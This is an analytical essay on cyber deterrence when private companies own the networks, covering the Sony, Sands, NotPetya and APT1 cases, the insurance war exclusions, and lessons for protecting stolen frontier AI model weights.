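# Cyber deterrence with privately owned infrastructure as a precedent for AI

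## Deterrence when companies own the networks

Cyber deterrence is the attempt to dissuade states, criminals and other groups from attacking computer networks. It takes most of its vocabulary from Cold War strategy, but governments do not own most of the systems it has to protect. Banks, power companies, telephone carriers and software firms run the networks that attackers would target, and they employ many of the people who would notice an intruder. Governments hold the means of retaliation, from sanctions and prosecutions to armed force. Any threat to attackers therefore depends on two parties with different interests, information and legal powers. A similar split now exists in frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), which private companies build and guard.

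The political scientist Joseph Nye, in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), describes deterrence as making people hold back from an act because they believe it will do them more harm than good. The two classic ways to create that belief are denial, which makes an attack unlikely to succeed or too difficult or expensive to carry out, and punishment, which threatens the attacker with harm afterwards. A bank practises denial when it separates its payment system from its email, and a government practises punishment when it promises sanctions against whoever breaks into the bank. *Deterrence by Denial* (2025), an annotated bibliography from the Royal Australian Navy, dates the pairing to 1960.

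A threat deters only if the deterrer can carry it out (capability), the attacker expects it to act (credibility), and the attacker knows which acts will bring a response (communication). In *Beyond Denial*, a Stimson Center report funded by Microsoft, Siebens and Pytlak (2025) point out that deterrence depends on what the attacker believes, so a bluff works for as long as the attacker believes it. They find communication especially weak in cyberspace. Governments have generally avoided saying in public which cyber operations would cross the armed attack threshold, the level of harm at which international law permits force in self-defence, and rivals probe to find out. Jasper, in a thesis for the University of Reading, found that existing strategies fell short of all three conditions.

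### The attacker's calculation

A simple inequality holds these ideas together. Suppose an attacker is considering one operation. It goes ahead if

sB − C − arP > 0

where s is the chance of success, B the benefit of succeeding, C the cost of mounting the attack, a the chance that the victim's side correctly identifies the attacker, r the chance that a government then responds, and P the penalty if it does. All six are the attacker's own estimates. Denial works on s and C, punishment on r and P. Nakao (2019), in *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment*, makes a similar division in a formal model of war, where denial raises the chance of defeating aggression and punishment raises the aggressor's costs.

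The numbers below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. In the starting case, B is 100, s is 0.5, C is 10, a is 0.8, r is 0.1 and P is 200.

| Case | sB | C | arP | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 50 | 10 | 16 | +24, attack |
| Better defence (s = 0.25) | 25 | 10 | 16 | −1, no attack |
| Likelier response (r = 0.3) | 50 | 10 | 48 | −8, no attack |
| Perfect attribution (a = 1) | 50 | 10 | 20 | +20, attack |

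Either halving the chance of success or trebling the chance of a response is just enough to stop the attack. Perfect attribution has almost no effect here, because an attacker who expects no response nine times in ten loses little by being identified. Trebling the penalty to 600 would in theory have the same effect as trebling r. But a government's threat to inflict 600 points of harm over a theft worth 100 is harder to believe, so r would probably fall as P rose.

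Companies mostly set s. Nye notes that most of the internet's component networks are private, and *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn 2025) finds that large technology companies do much of the work of stopping attacks by monitoring their clients, repairing flaws and sharing information. Microsoft reports blocking 600 million attacks a day on its customers, and Cloudflare counted 21.3 million denial-of-service attacks (floods of traffic meant to knock a site offline) in 2024. Siebens and Pytlak cite both figures. Both are the vendors' own tallies and count trivial attacks together with serious ones, so they are better evidence of who blocks attacks than of how much danger there is.

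Governments set r and P. A company can sue or cut off a customer, but only a state can impose sanctions or retaliate diplomatically. Lohn adds that national governments have a unique role in defence because they have the authority and ability to break into rivals' networks.

Governments and companies both affect a. Governments can combine network evidence with reports from human spies and intercepted messages. Security companies see malicious code on their customers' machines, and when they publish a finding, a government doesn't have to reveal its own sources. Private researchers sometimes find what a state has missed. When centrifuges at Natanz kept breaking, Iran blamed faulty parts, poor engineering and domestic sabotage. European security researchers found the malicious program responsible, Stuxnet.

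Governments can also push s down, with security rules, mandatory incident reports and help for the insurance market, and companies can push r down. Nye describes firms that fear reprisals against their business and find it cheaper to absorb the theft of their secrets than to support a response. He also observes that poor security often costs the country more than it costs the firm, which gives firms a reason to spend too little. In the worked example, either remedy is sufficient by itself, so the company and the government can each wait for the other to act. NSI's (2019) slides on the theory of cyber deterrence leave open what follows when offence stays with government while defence spreads across the private sector.

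The inequality treats each attacker alone, so it leaves out how suspicion of one attacker affects the others. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models several possible attackers facing one defender, who wants to punish only the guilty one. The defender may see an attack that never happened, miss one that did, or blame the wrong party. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after every incident and suspects the others less. The others then face less risk of punishment, so they attack more often too. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence exploited this at the 2018 Winter Olympics by routing its attack through North Korean internet addresses.

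Better attribution does not always improve deterrence. In the model of Baliga and colleagues, fewer false alarms help, but a defender who pursues too much certainty can weaken deterrence. In the terms used here, a and r are not independent, and an investigator who demands more proof can reduce responses by more than they improve accuracy. Baliga and colleagues also conclude that a defender should aim extra retaliation at the attackers it can most easily deter, who are not necessarily the most aggressive.

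### What changed from the nuclear case

During the Cold War, the state owned the weapons and the warning radars and satellites, and it made the decision to retaliate. The threat did not depend on private firms securing their systems. Defence against a nuclear strike was so difficult that denial lost most of its importance, and people came to use "deterrence" to mean punishment. The United States aimed to prevent every nuclear attack, and only nine states have the weapons. In the inequality, a was close to 1 and P was enormous, so even a doubtful r could keep the result far below zero.

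Cyber deterrence is not that simple. The Pentagon alone has reported more than 10 million attempted intrusions a day, so nobody can treat each one as a failure of deterrence. Nye thinks crime is a better comparison than nuclear war, because governments try to limit crime but do not expect to end it.

Another difference is that cyber weapons often have to stay secret. A state can parade a missile without making it less dangerous, but a cyber weapon often depends on a software flaw that the other side will repair as soon as it learns of it. Showing the capability can therefore destroy it, which means two of the three conditions can conflict. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) studies a game in which a defender can advertise its power to retaliate but the attacker cannot check the claim. Signalling still deters in some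 of the game's equilibria, so the problem makes deterrence harder but does not rule it out.

Identifying an attacker also takes time. William Lynn, then US deputy secretary of defence, wrote in 2010 that a missile comes with a return address and a computer virus generally does not, and that the forensic work could take months if it succeeded at all. When thieves took 76 million addresses from the bank JPMorgan Chase, many observers blamed Russia. In 2015 the Justice Department identified a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American. A government that had retaliated on first impressions would have hit the wrong target. A government may also have to persuade the public that retaliation is just, and releasing the evidence may expose the methods it needs for the next case.

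### Nye's four means

Nye adds entanglement and norms to punishment and denial as reasons an attacker might hold back. He concedes that purists would not call these deterrence, but he regards the disagreement as mainly about words.

Entanglement exists where a successful attack would also hurt the attacker. A Chinese attack that blacked out much of the United States would damage an economy on which China's own growth depends. Nye's evidence that governments weigh such losses comes from outside cyberspace. In 2009 the Chinese military urged its government to sell some of its dollar holdings to punish the United States for selling arms to Taiwan. The central bank pointed out what this would cost China, and the government sided with the bank. North Korea, with few ties to the world economy, has much less to lose. In the inequality, the attacker's self-inflicted loss E is subtracted from the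 prize, so sB becomes s(B − E). With E at 50, the starting case drops from +24 to −1, the same result as if the defender had halved s. This effect doesn't require anyone to identify the attacker.

Norms work through reputation. A state that attacks a target most others regard as off limits loses standing, even if no one retaliates. Nye doubts that governments could ban cyber weapons as a class, because a single line of code may separate a weapon from an ordinary program, and nobody could verify that a stockpile was gone. He is more hopeful about a taboo on attacking certain targets, such as civilian infrastructure in peacetime, an approach that a UN group of government experts took in 2015. A norm subtracts aN, where N is the reputational loss. Unlike entanglement, a norm requires attribution, but it does not require a government willing to strike back.

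The four means suit different attackers. Denial stops many criminals and weaker states but not the best intelligence services, which will get through most defences given time. Punishment can reach both states and criminals if someone identifies them. Entanglement and norms restrain major powers more than isolated states. Companies have a part in all four means. For example, trade and investment by multinationals account for a large part of the entanglement between economies.

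### Whether cyber deterrence is possible

Many specialists think deterrence is the wrong approach to cyberspace. In C4ISRNET's *Meet the scholar challenging the cyber deterrence paradigm* (2017), the political scientist Richard Harknett objected that deterrence counts as a success when nothing happens, but activity in cyberspace is constant. He and Michael Fischerkeller had made the case in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Deterrence is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017). In *Toward a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace*, Fischerkeller (2017) argued that networks are so connected that rivals cannot avoid contact, that skilled operators can hide who they are, and that states that waited and threatened were losing ground to those that acted. Harknett and Fischerkeller proposed persistent engagement, which became US Cyber Command's doctrine of contesting adversaries continuously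 instead of waiting to retaliate.

Denial also has critics. Siebens and Pytlak argue that an army that fails to take a hill loses soldiers, while a hacker who fails to enter a network may lose one tool and will have learned something about the defences. The worked example supports this. With s at 0.25, a single attempt was worth −1. If the attacker tries twice, at a cost of 10 each time and with the same risk of punishment for the whole campaign, the chance of at least one success rises to about 0.44 and the result goes back up to nearly +8. Soesanto (2022) makes a related objection to resilience, the ability to absorb an attack and recover, in *Cyber Deterrence Revisited*. He argues that a network that recovers well has still been attacked, so deterrence in its original sense has failed. Both objections have force when the attacker is a patient intelligence service, but less when the attackers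 are criminals, who have limited time and money and plenty of easier targets.

Defenders of deterrence reply that the sceptics are judging it by the less serious attacks. Nye quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay: "deterrence works where it is needed most, yet it usually fails everywhere else." An attack that killed people or wrecked a power grid would bring the full effort of the victim's intelligence agencies and a response that could include military force. If a and r are 0.9 and P is 1,000, an attacker with an even chance of winning a prize worth 500, at a cost of 50, has an expected payoff of −610. Espionage is harder to deter. Siebens and Pytlak suggest that governments hesitate to punish it harshly because they spy too and do not want the same treatment.

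The record is consistent with this reply but does not prove it. Pijpers and Arnold note in *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence* that no catastrophic cyberattack has occurred, despite millions of intrusions every day. Fear of retaliation may be the reason. Another possible reason is that such attacks are difficult, since attackers often cannot predict what their code will do in a complex network or whether it will spread back to them. Even individual cases are hard to interpret. President Obama reportedly warned President Putin in September 2016 against interfering in the American election, and sent another warning over a crisis hotline eight days before the vote. Russian hacking seemed to slow, and the administration called this a success. Critics replied that Russia had already got most of what it wanted.

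Better data might settle some of this, but militaries classify it. Soesanto blames that secrecy for much of the stagnation in the academic debate, where his keyword search found 759 publications in 2018 and only 368 in 2021. He also asks what exactly governments want to deter, and the dispute seems much smaller once that is answered. Fischerkeller and Harknett themselves describe rivals who tacitly agree to compete hard but short of armed conflict, which concedes that something restrains them from going further. The disagreement is about what to do below that level, and in The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace*, Nye called the choice between deterrence and a more offensive doctrine a false one. Most intrusions into companies' networks fall short of armed conflict, where r is small and companies have to rely mostly on their own defences.

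Frontier AI has a similar ownership structure. A few companies hold the model weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The companies decide how well to guard them, but only governments can punish a foreign state for taking them. Cyber deterrence is a good precedent if attacks on AI companies are like most other intrusions, which are frequent, survivable, and worth a moderate amount to the attacker. It is a bad precedent if a single theft could shift the balance of power between states, because the aim is then total prevention again, with a private firm responsible for security. If B in the starting case rises from 100 to 1,000, the defender must hold s below 0.026 to deter the attack, instead of below 0.26. Unlike a bank or a power company, an AI company also owns the capability that rivals fear. A rival might attack to stop the work rather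 than to copy it, and a government might come to see the company itself as a party it needs to restrain.

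## Sony Pictures and NotPetya: when an attack on companies concerns the state

In the inequality above, r is the chance that a government responds once it knows who attacked. No rule sets r in advance when the victim is a private company. In 2014 two American companies suffered similar destructive attacks, and the US government responded to one within weeks but hardly responded to the other. Three years later the NotPetya malware hit thousands of firms at once, and courts and insurers had to decide who pays when a state causes a private loss.

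### A studio and a casino

In late November 2014 Sony Pictures Entertainment confirmed that attackers had destroyed systems and stolen large amounts of data. Thousands of its computers stopped working, and it took its whole network offline. A group calling itself the Guardians of Peace claimed responsibility, then threatened Sony, its employees and the cinemas that showed its films. The dispute was over *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill North Korea's leader. Sony cancelled the film's Christmas Day release.

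Sony had called in the FBI within hours, and in December the bureau publicly blamed the North Korean government. The FBI's *Update in Sony Investigation* gave three technical reasons. The data-wiping code shared specific lines and encryption methods with earlier North Korean malware. Internet addresses written into the code had communicated with known North Korean infrastructure. The tools resembled those used against South Korean banks and broadcasters in 2013. The FBI held back other evidence to protect its sources, so outsiders had to take part of the case on trust. The bureau said the combination of destruction and coercion set this attack apart from the many other intrusions it had seen.

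President Obama promised a proportional response but would not call the attack an act of war. He called it "an act of cybervandalism that was very costly, very expensive" (McDuffee, 2014). He also stood by his criticism of Sony for pulling the film. He worried that if a foreign dictator could disrupt a company's distribution, Americans might start censoring themselves, and news organisations would be next (WGBH, 2014). A commentary in Foreign Policy (2014) objected that the word "vandalism" played down a destructive attack by a state and served only to reduce the pressure on Obama to retaliate. He may well have chosen the word for that reason, since calling the attack war would have raised the question of armed force, whereas governments answer crimes such as vandalism with prosecutions and penalties. The United States imposed sanctions on North Korea in January 2015. In 2018 the Justice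 Department charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, who has never stood trial.

The other company was Las Vegas Sands, the casino company. In February 2014 attackers wiped data from its networks and put a picture of its owner, Sheldon Adelson, on its website. Infosecurity Magazine's *Iran Blamed for Destructive Cyber Blitz on Sands Casino* describes staff ripping cables out of computers to stop the damage spreading. It identifies the likely motive as Adelson's remark that the United States should use a nuclear weapon on Tehran if Iran kept its nuclear programme. The attackers also took customers' credit card and Social Security numbers, according to the Hartford Business Journal. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate a year later that Iranian actors were implicated, and he ranked the attack with the one on Sony. No presidential statement or sanctions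 comparable to those in the Sony case followed. The Foreign Policy commentary appeared in the same month that reporters revealed details of the Sands attack, but it still described the attack on Sony as the first significant one of its kind on the United States.

A post on the national security blog emptywheel, *Why Didn't the Government Make a Bigger Deal*, asked what explained the difference in the government's response. Cooperation doesn't explain it, because both companies reported promptly and worked closely with the FBI, according to Carlin (2015), *Assistant Attorney General John P. Carlin Delivers Remarks*. Official status doesn't explain it either, because the US list of critical infrastructure has a "commercial facilities" sector that covers both film studios and casinos. Free speech, which Obama stressed, explains only part of it, since both attacks were reprisals for something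 an American had said or filmed.

But the Sands attackers punished a remark Adelson had already made, while Sony's attackers made a public demand, threatened cinemas, and got what they wanted, at least at first. If the government had said nothing, it would have seemed to accept the result. Speed probably mattered too. The FBI named North Korea while the story was still on the front pages, but the Sands attack was a year old by the time Clapper spoke about it. Diplomacy may also have played a part, since in 2014 the United States was negotiating with Iran over its nuclear programme and had no comparable talks with North Korea to protect. Siebens and Pytlak found in their consultations that governments weigh any accusation against their other interests and sometimes decide it isn't worth making. Nothing on the public record confirms that this happened with Sands.

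The Sony Pictures and NotPetya attacks give attackers a reason to avoid publicity. A state that wrecks a company's computers can expect a lower r if it neither makes demands nor threatens the public than if it does both.

### What the law settles

The highest threshold is an armed attack, against which Article 51 of the UN Charter recognises a state's right to defend itself by force. In its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, the International Court of Justice reserved the term for the gravest uses of force and identified "scale and effects" as the criteria. Schmitt's *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations* applies the same test to cyber operations, so an operation that does enough harm can qualify even though the weapon was code. The manual is influential, but independent experts wrote it and it does not bind states. A workshop summary from the Estonian Ministry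 of Foreign Affairs (2024) describes the coming third edition as "academic work, not law".

States mostly accept the test and disagree about what passes it. CCDCOE's *Self-defence*, a collection of national positions from a NATO-affiliated research centre in Tallinn, shows how far they differ:

- Denmark gives the example of an attack on air traffic control that makes planes crash.
- France would also count considerable economic damage, and would add up the effects of several smaller attacks.
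- Finland leaves open whether the collapse of a country's financial system would qualify, and thinks nobody can set a precise numerical threshold.
- The United States holds that any illegal use of force permits self-defence, where most other states require something graver.
- Brazil excludes attacks by private groups that no state controls, while Denmark and Germany would sometimes include them.

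Germany says that judging whether a cyberattack is grave enough to count as an armed attack is "a political decision taken in the framework of international law". France noted in 2019 that no state had yet classified a cyberattack against it as an armed attack.

It is settled that the UN Charter applies to cyber operations, and that an operation that killed many people or destroyed a lot of property would qualify. It is disputed whether an operation qualifies if it only causes economic loss, or if it disables computers without physically damaging them. Most of what happened at Sony was the latter. Nobody was hurt, and Obama's refusal to call it war was both politically convenient and the ordinary legal reading.

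Article 5 of NATO's treaty uses the same legal term, treating an armed attack on one member as an attack on all. The allies have agreed that serious cyber activity could count as an armed attack, including through its cumulative effects. Siebens and Pytlak point out that the allies have published no criteria for this and would decide case by case. The Congressional Research Service (2024) notes that the US State and Defense Departments think a cyberattack could trigger mutual defence treaties, although an armed attack in cyberspace "remains undefined". Even if a cyberattack did count, Article 5 lets each ally decide what action is necessary, and that action need not be military.

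Critical infrastructure is a domestic policy category, which US law defines as systems so vital that their incapacity or destruction would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health. Companies in this category receive federal advice and threat information, and in some sectors they are regulated, but the government gains no additional right to retaliate when they are attacked. The 2015 UN norm against attacking critical infrastructure in peacetime is voluntary. The US list also includes casinos, which makes it too broad for an attacker to work out which targets would bring a response.

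When a cyberattack falls below the armed attack threshold, a government can still expel diplomats or cut off trade without showing that the attacker broke the law, as long as it breaks no obligation of its own. If the attacker did break international law, the victim state can also take countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful and must not involve force. In 2015 Obama signed an executive order that allows sanctions for "significant malicious cyber-enabled activities", a standard far lower than armed attack. A government can therefore impose most of the penalty P in the inequality without crossing any legal threshold. Whether it does so is a political choice, which is why the Sony and Sands cases could end so differently under the same law.

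### NotPetya and the war exclusion

NotPetya began when intruders broke into the small Ukrainian software firm that made M.E.Doc, an accounting program that companies used to send tax data to the Ukrainian government. They hid back doors in the program's routine updates, which customers' machines downloaded automatically. On 27 June 2017 the attackers released code that scrambled data and displayed a ransom demand, but most victims had no way to recover their files.

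One of those customers was the American drug maker Merck. The judgment of the New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division, in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023) traces the infection to a single server in Merck's Ukrainian office. The malware reached about 10,000 of the company's machines in ninety seconds, 20,000 in five minutes and eventually more than 40,000, disrupting production, research and sales. It spread to at least 64 countries, including Russia, where it infected the oil company Rosneft. A White House assessment put the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion. If Russia was responsible, entanglement did not deter it, perhaps because the attackers did not foresee how far their code would spread.

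In February 2018 the British and American governments publicly blamed the Russian military for NotPetya. Russia denied responsibility and pointed to its own infected systems. The US Treasury cited the attack when it imposed sanctions the following month. No government called it an armed attack, and no NATO member invoked Article 5.

Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under property policies that covered the corruption of data. Its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government or its agents. Their consultant had concluded with high confidence that people working for Russia were very likely behind the attack. The insurers argued that "hostile" covers anything a government does out of ill will. By the time of the appeal, about $699 million in claims against eight insurers was still in dispute.

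The court ruled for Merck in May 2023. New Jersey judges read exclusions narrowly, and the court held that this one required military action. In one of the cases it reviewed from the past century, a military flare drifted onto a milk plant near Saigon and burned it. The exclusion applied because the flare was part of a combat operation. In another, two merchant ships collided in a wartime convoy, but the loss did not count as a war loss because bad navigation had caused it. The court thought an attack through accounting software was more like the collision. The trial judge had also said that the insurers knew cyberattacks were becoming common but had left their old wording unchanged.

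Merck disputed that Russia was responsible, but attribution didn't decide the case because the appeal court said the exclusion would not apply even if a government had launched the attack. *What is Hostile or Warlike?*, a critique from the insurers' side by the law firm Kennedys, called the trial ruling wrong because it introduced an undefined idea of "traditional" warfare and relied on cases from before the internet. The appeal court's requirement of a military link is easier to defend. Its finding that the attack fell "wholly outside the context of any armed conflict" is harder to defend, because Russian-backed forces had been fighting in eastern Ukraine since 2014. The remaining insurers settled with Merck, so no higher court has resolved the point. Zurich had refused to pay the food company Mondelez under a similar exclusion, and the two settled in 2022.

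Insurers responded by rewriting the exclusion, and the new wording made attribution matter. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, announced in August 2022 that from March 2023 every standalone cyber policy must exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security (Simmons & Simmons, *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance*, 2026). Each policy must also set out how the insurer and the customer will agree on which state was responsible. According to Turk's *State backed cyber attack wordings* (2024), the reason for the exclusion is that states may design attacks to cause systemic failures, and an insurer could then face claims from a great many customers at once.

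Two model clauses from the Lloyd's Market Association show how the drafting developed: *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (November 2021) and *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 3* (January 2023).

| | Merck's policy | 2021 clause | 2023 clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| State acts excluded | Hostile or warlike action | Cyber operations in a war; retaliation between seven named powers; operations that badly harm a state's essential services or security | Cyber operations in a war or immediate preparation for one; operations that badly harm a state's essential services or security |
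| Role of government attribution | Not mentioned | The main factor, though not the only one | One kind of evidence |
| Payment while attribution is pending | Not mentioned | None | No special rule |
| Copying of data | Not mentioned | Outside the definition of a cyber operation | Inside the definition |

Under the 2021 clause, Merck's insurers would have owed nothing for any machine if NotPetya was part of Russia's war against Ukraine. If it was a separate operation that crippled Ukrainian services, they would have owed nothing for the machines in Ukraine, but Merck could still have claimed for those in New Jersey, because the exclusion would not apply to computers outside the damaged country. Merck might have waited a long time for the money. The main evidence of who attacked the American machines would have been the US government's attribution, and the government took nearly eight months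 to accuse Russia publicly. An insurer can withhold payment in the meantime if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a state. If the government never decides, or takes unreasonably long, the insurer has to prove its case with other evidence.

When a government names an attacker to deter future attacks, the victim may therefore lose its insurance payment. The 2023 clause weakens that connection by treating an official accusation as only one kind of evidence. Jenner & Block's *The State of the Insurance Market for Cyber Incidents* notes that insurers can also choose a version with no attribution terms. Simmons & Simmons call the new wordings largely untested, so it is unclear how a court would read them.

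### Stolen model weights

Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of a frontier model and leaves the company's systems running normally. This is not an armed attack under the scale-and-effects test, because it injures nobody and damages nothing. France's position comes closest to covering it, since France accepts that an operation without physical effects might be a use of force and gives the example of penetrating military systems to weaken French defences. A government could try to extend that to a laboratory whose models its armed forces rely on. But France also says that many uses of force fall short of an armed attack, so the theft would probably not count as one. NATO's Article 5 also requires an armed attack, so it probably wouldn't apply either.

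The serious harm from stolen weights would come when someone used the model. If the thief used it to black out a city, that might be an armed attack. The theft by itself wouldn't justify force, since France, Germany and Brazil all reject strikes against a danger that is not yet imminent. By the time the danger was imminent, the thief could have made many copies.

Designating an AI developer as critical infrastructure would not change much. The developer could plausibly qualify, since information technology is already one of the US critical infrastructure sectors. But the definition concerns systems whose incapacity or destruction would hurt the country, and a model still works after someone copies it.

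The remaining factor is political judgment, and a theft of weights would give a government less reason to respond than the Sony attack did. It would involve no wrecked computers and no public demand, and the company might not notice it for months. Most governments would regard it as espionage, which they seldom punish severely. China promised in 2015 not to steal trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage, but a state that took a model for its armed forces could say that the promise didn't apply. Some proposals for AI recommend declaring a policy in advance, which could raise r by committing the government before a theft.

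A theft of weights is more likely to cross the insurers' threshold than any other. The 2023 clause counts copying as a cyber operation, and it excludes losses from any operation that does major harm to a state's security or defence, even if every service keeps running. An AI company that wanted Washington to retaliate would have good reason to argue that the theft had damaged national security, but its insurer could use the same argument to refuse the claim, if the policy covered such a loss at all.

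## The APT1 report: companies name the attacker

On 12 January 2010 Google announced that intruders had stolen intellectual property from it in an attack "originating from China". According to Google's *A new approach to China* (2010), the same operation had targeted at least twenty other large companies, and a main aim was to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. The attackers had apparently got into only two accounts, where they saw subject lines and details such as the date of creation. Google did not accuse the Chinese government, and the next day the security researcher Villeneuve noted in *Google's New Approach* (2010) that the government's role was still unclear. But Google did impose a penalty of its own, saying it would stop censoring its Chinese search engine even if that meant closing its offices in the country.

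Three years later, Mandiant, an American security firm that companies hire to investigate break-ins, went further and named a unit of the Chinese army as the attacker.

### From 141 victims to one army unit

In January 2010 Mandiant wrote that the Chinese government might be authorising computer intrusions, but that nobody could determine how far it was involved. Mandiant's *APT1* (2013) reversed that judgment. APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for well-resourced intruders who keep returning to the same victims. Mandiant was tracking more than 20 such groups from China and considered APT1 the most prolific. Since 2006 the group had broken into at least 141 organisations in 20 industries, 115 of them in the United States. It took blueprints, price lists, test results and executives' emails, including 6.5 terabytes from a single organisation in ten months. In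 the 91 cases where Mandiant could tell how long the group kept its access, the average was 356 days.

The technical evidence pointed to Shanghai. APT1 reached its victims through hijacked computers in other countries, and Mandiant recorded 1,905 logins to those computers over two years. The intruder's keyboard was set to Simplified Chinese in 97% of the logins, and 817 of the 832 internet addresses involved were in China. Mandiant also found 614 addresses communicating through a relay tool, and all but one were in four Shanghai address blocks, two of which serve the Pudong New Area.

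Mandiant then looked for an organisation in Pudong that could run such a campaign. Unit 61398 is the cover name for a bureau of the Chinese army's signals intelligence department, and it has a 12-storey building there. University notices and academic papers showed that the unit wanted recruits who knew English and computer security. In an internal memo that Mandiant found online, managers at the state-owned carrier China Telecom agreed to give the unit special fibre-optic connections because "national defense construction is important".

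The hackers' carelessness gave Mandiant more evidence. One, who signed his malicious code "UglyGorilla", had asked on a Chinese military forum in 2004 whether China had cyber troops, and had given his name elsewhere as Wang Dong. Another used a Shanghai mobile phone to register email accounts, and a third gave his location as Pudong. Because China blocked Facebook and Twitter, hackers who wanted to use them found it easiest to log in from the foreign computers they had hijacked, where Mandiant could see them.

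None of this evidence showed that an intruder was inside the building. Mandiant compared APT1 with Unit 61398 on mission, skills, scale, location and infrastructure, and found that they matched. The only other explanation it could think of was that a secret organisation with the same skills was doing similar work "right outside of Unit 61398's gates".

### Objections to the inference

The security research firm Thinkst (2013) objected that Mandiant had not explained how it decided which intrusions belonged to APT1. Mandiant said that a single marker, such as a familiar tool, was not enough, but it didn't say how many were needed, so nobody else could rebuild the group from the published data. Thinkst also asked how many intrusions Mandiant would have assigned to APT1 if they had not led back to Shanghai. If analysts had used Shanghai addresses to sort intrusions into the group, the finding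 that the group worked from Shanghai was partly circular.

The location evidence was also weaker than it looked. Thinkst pointed out that the area in question was about the size of Los Angeles. In *More on Mandiant's APT1 Report*, the security analyst Jeffrey Carr (2013) added that NEC, Intel and many other technology companies had offices within eight miles of the unit and would use the same carrier's cables. China also had more free proxy servers than any other country, so outsiders could have routed their traffic through it. Carr found careless errors in Mandiant's geography too, including an address it placed "across the river" from the unit that was actually 33 kilometres away.

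The Internet Governance Project's *China, the US and cybersecurity* (2013) accepted that an organised group was working in Pudong, probably with at least tacit government approval, but reserved judgment on whether it was the army. The targets covered only four of the seven strategic industries in China's five-year plan, although Mandiant had suggested that they followed the plan. The paper also estimated that 20 to 30 people could have run the 937 servers Mandiant had identified, while Mandiant had proposed hundreds. It also questioned why an army unit would steal commercial secrets.

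Most of these objections cast doubt on the army's role more than on China's, and later evidence mostly supported Mandiant. The leaders of both congressional intelligence committees backed the report, and Senator Dianne Feinstein called its findings "essentially correct". In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five officers of Unit 61398, including Wang Dong. The indictment also suggests an answer to the question about commercial secrets, alleging that the unit assigned one of the five to do programming for a Chinese state-owned company, which included building a "secret" database of intelligence on the iron and steel industries.

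This confirmation is limited because the five officers have never stood trial and the prosecutors may have used some of Mandiant's work. The estimate of the unit's size is still doubtful, because Mandiant based it largely on the size of the unit's buildings.

### Whether exposure reduced the intrusions

The charges were the first the United States had brought against state actors for hacking. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* lists 31 counts and names five companies and one trade union as victims. Officers allegedly took Westinghouse's designs for power plant pipes while the company was negotiating with a Chinese state-owned firm, and copied the solar manufacturer SolarWorld's correspondence with its lawyers during a trade dispute. China summoned the American ambassador and suspended cooperation on cyber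 issues, according to Tandon's *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China* (2014).

In September 2015, after news reports that the United States was preparing sanctions, President Xi Jinping visited Washington. *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), a transcript in the Public Papers of the Presidents, records both leaders promising that their governments would not conduct or knowingly support the online theft of intellectual property. Obama specified theft "for commercial advantage", which left both countries free to spy for military and political purposes.

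The best-known data on what happened next come from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by FireEye, the security company that had bought Mandiant. It covers 262 successful intrusions by 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. Of the intrusions, 182 were in the United States and 80 elsewhere. The monthly figures in the timeline below come from FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

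| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2013 | Mandiant publishes its report on APT1 |
| February 2014 | Xi takes charge of a new body for internet security |
| April 2014 | FireEye counts more than 70 intrusions |
| May 2014 | The United States charges five officers |
| Mid-2014 | The decline begins |
| September 2015 | Obama and Xi announce their commitment |
| December 2015 | Xi reorganises the army's cyber forces |
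| May 2016 | FireEye counts fewer than five intrusions |

The count was still above 70 fourteen months after publication, so publication alone did not stop the intrusions. The decline began soon after the indictment and more than a year before the Obama–Xi commitment. FireEye thought the APT1 report had mattered indirectly, by giving the US government political support for confronting China. Edward Snowden's disclosures about American spying, which began a few months after the report, weakened that advantage. Mandiant's founder, Kevin Mandia, said in NDTV's *Chinese economic cyber espionage plummets in the US* that the various pressures on China "all contributed to a positive result".

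Chinese politics may also explain the decline. Xi's anti-corruption campaign, under way by early 2013, targeted officials who used state resources for their own purposes. An army unit doing work for a steel company might have come under scrutiny. The reorganisation of December 2015 came too late to have started the decline but could have prolonged it.

Better concealment may also explain some of the fall. After a report in late 2014 exposed one group's favourite tool, the group replaced many of its tools and made some of the new ones harder to detect. A second group stopped breaking into American organisations and turned to Taiwan, India and Japan. A third, which was attacking chemical companies, changed nothing. The blog emptywheel suggested that the recent figures might rise as companies discovered intrusions that had begun months or years before. Mandiant had found that intruders stayed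 in a network for an average of 356 days, so many intrusions from the year before FireEye's count would not yet have been discovered. The delay explains the fall in 2014 less convincingly, because victims had had nearly two years to notice.

A breakdown by country over time would help separate these explanations. A fall in intrusions against American victims alone would point to American pressure, while an equal fall everywhere would better fit reform or concealment. But FireEye's monthly series combines the United States with 25 other countries, and FireEye could see only some intrusions, depending on who its customers were. It had little reason to invent a decline, though. IBTimes UK's *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs* reports that the company cut its 2016 revenue forecast from at least $780 million to at most $728 million, partly because its investigations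 were becoming shorter and smaller.

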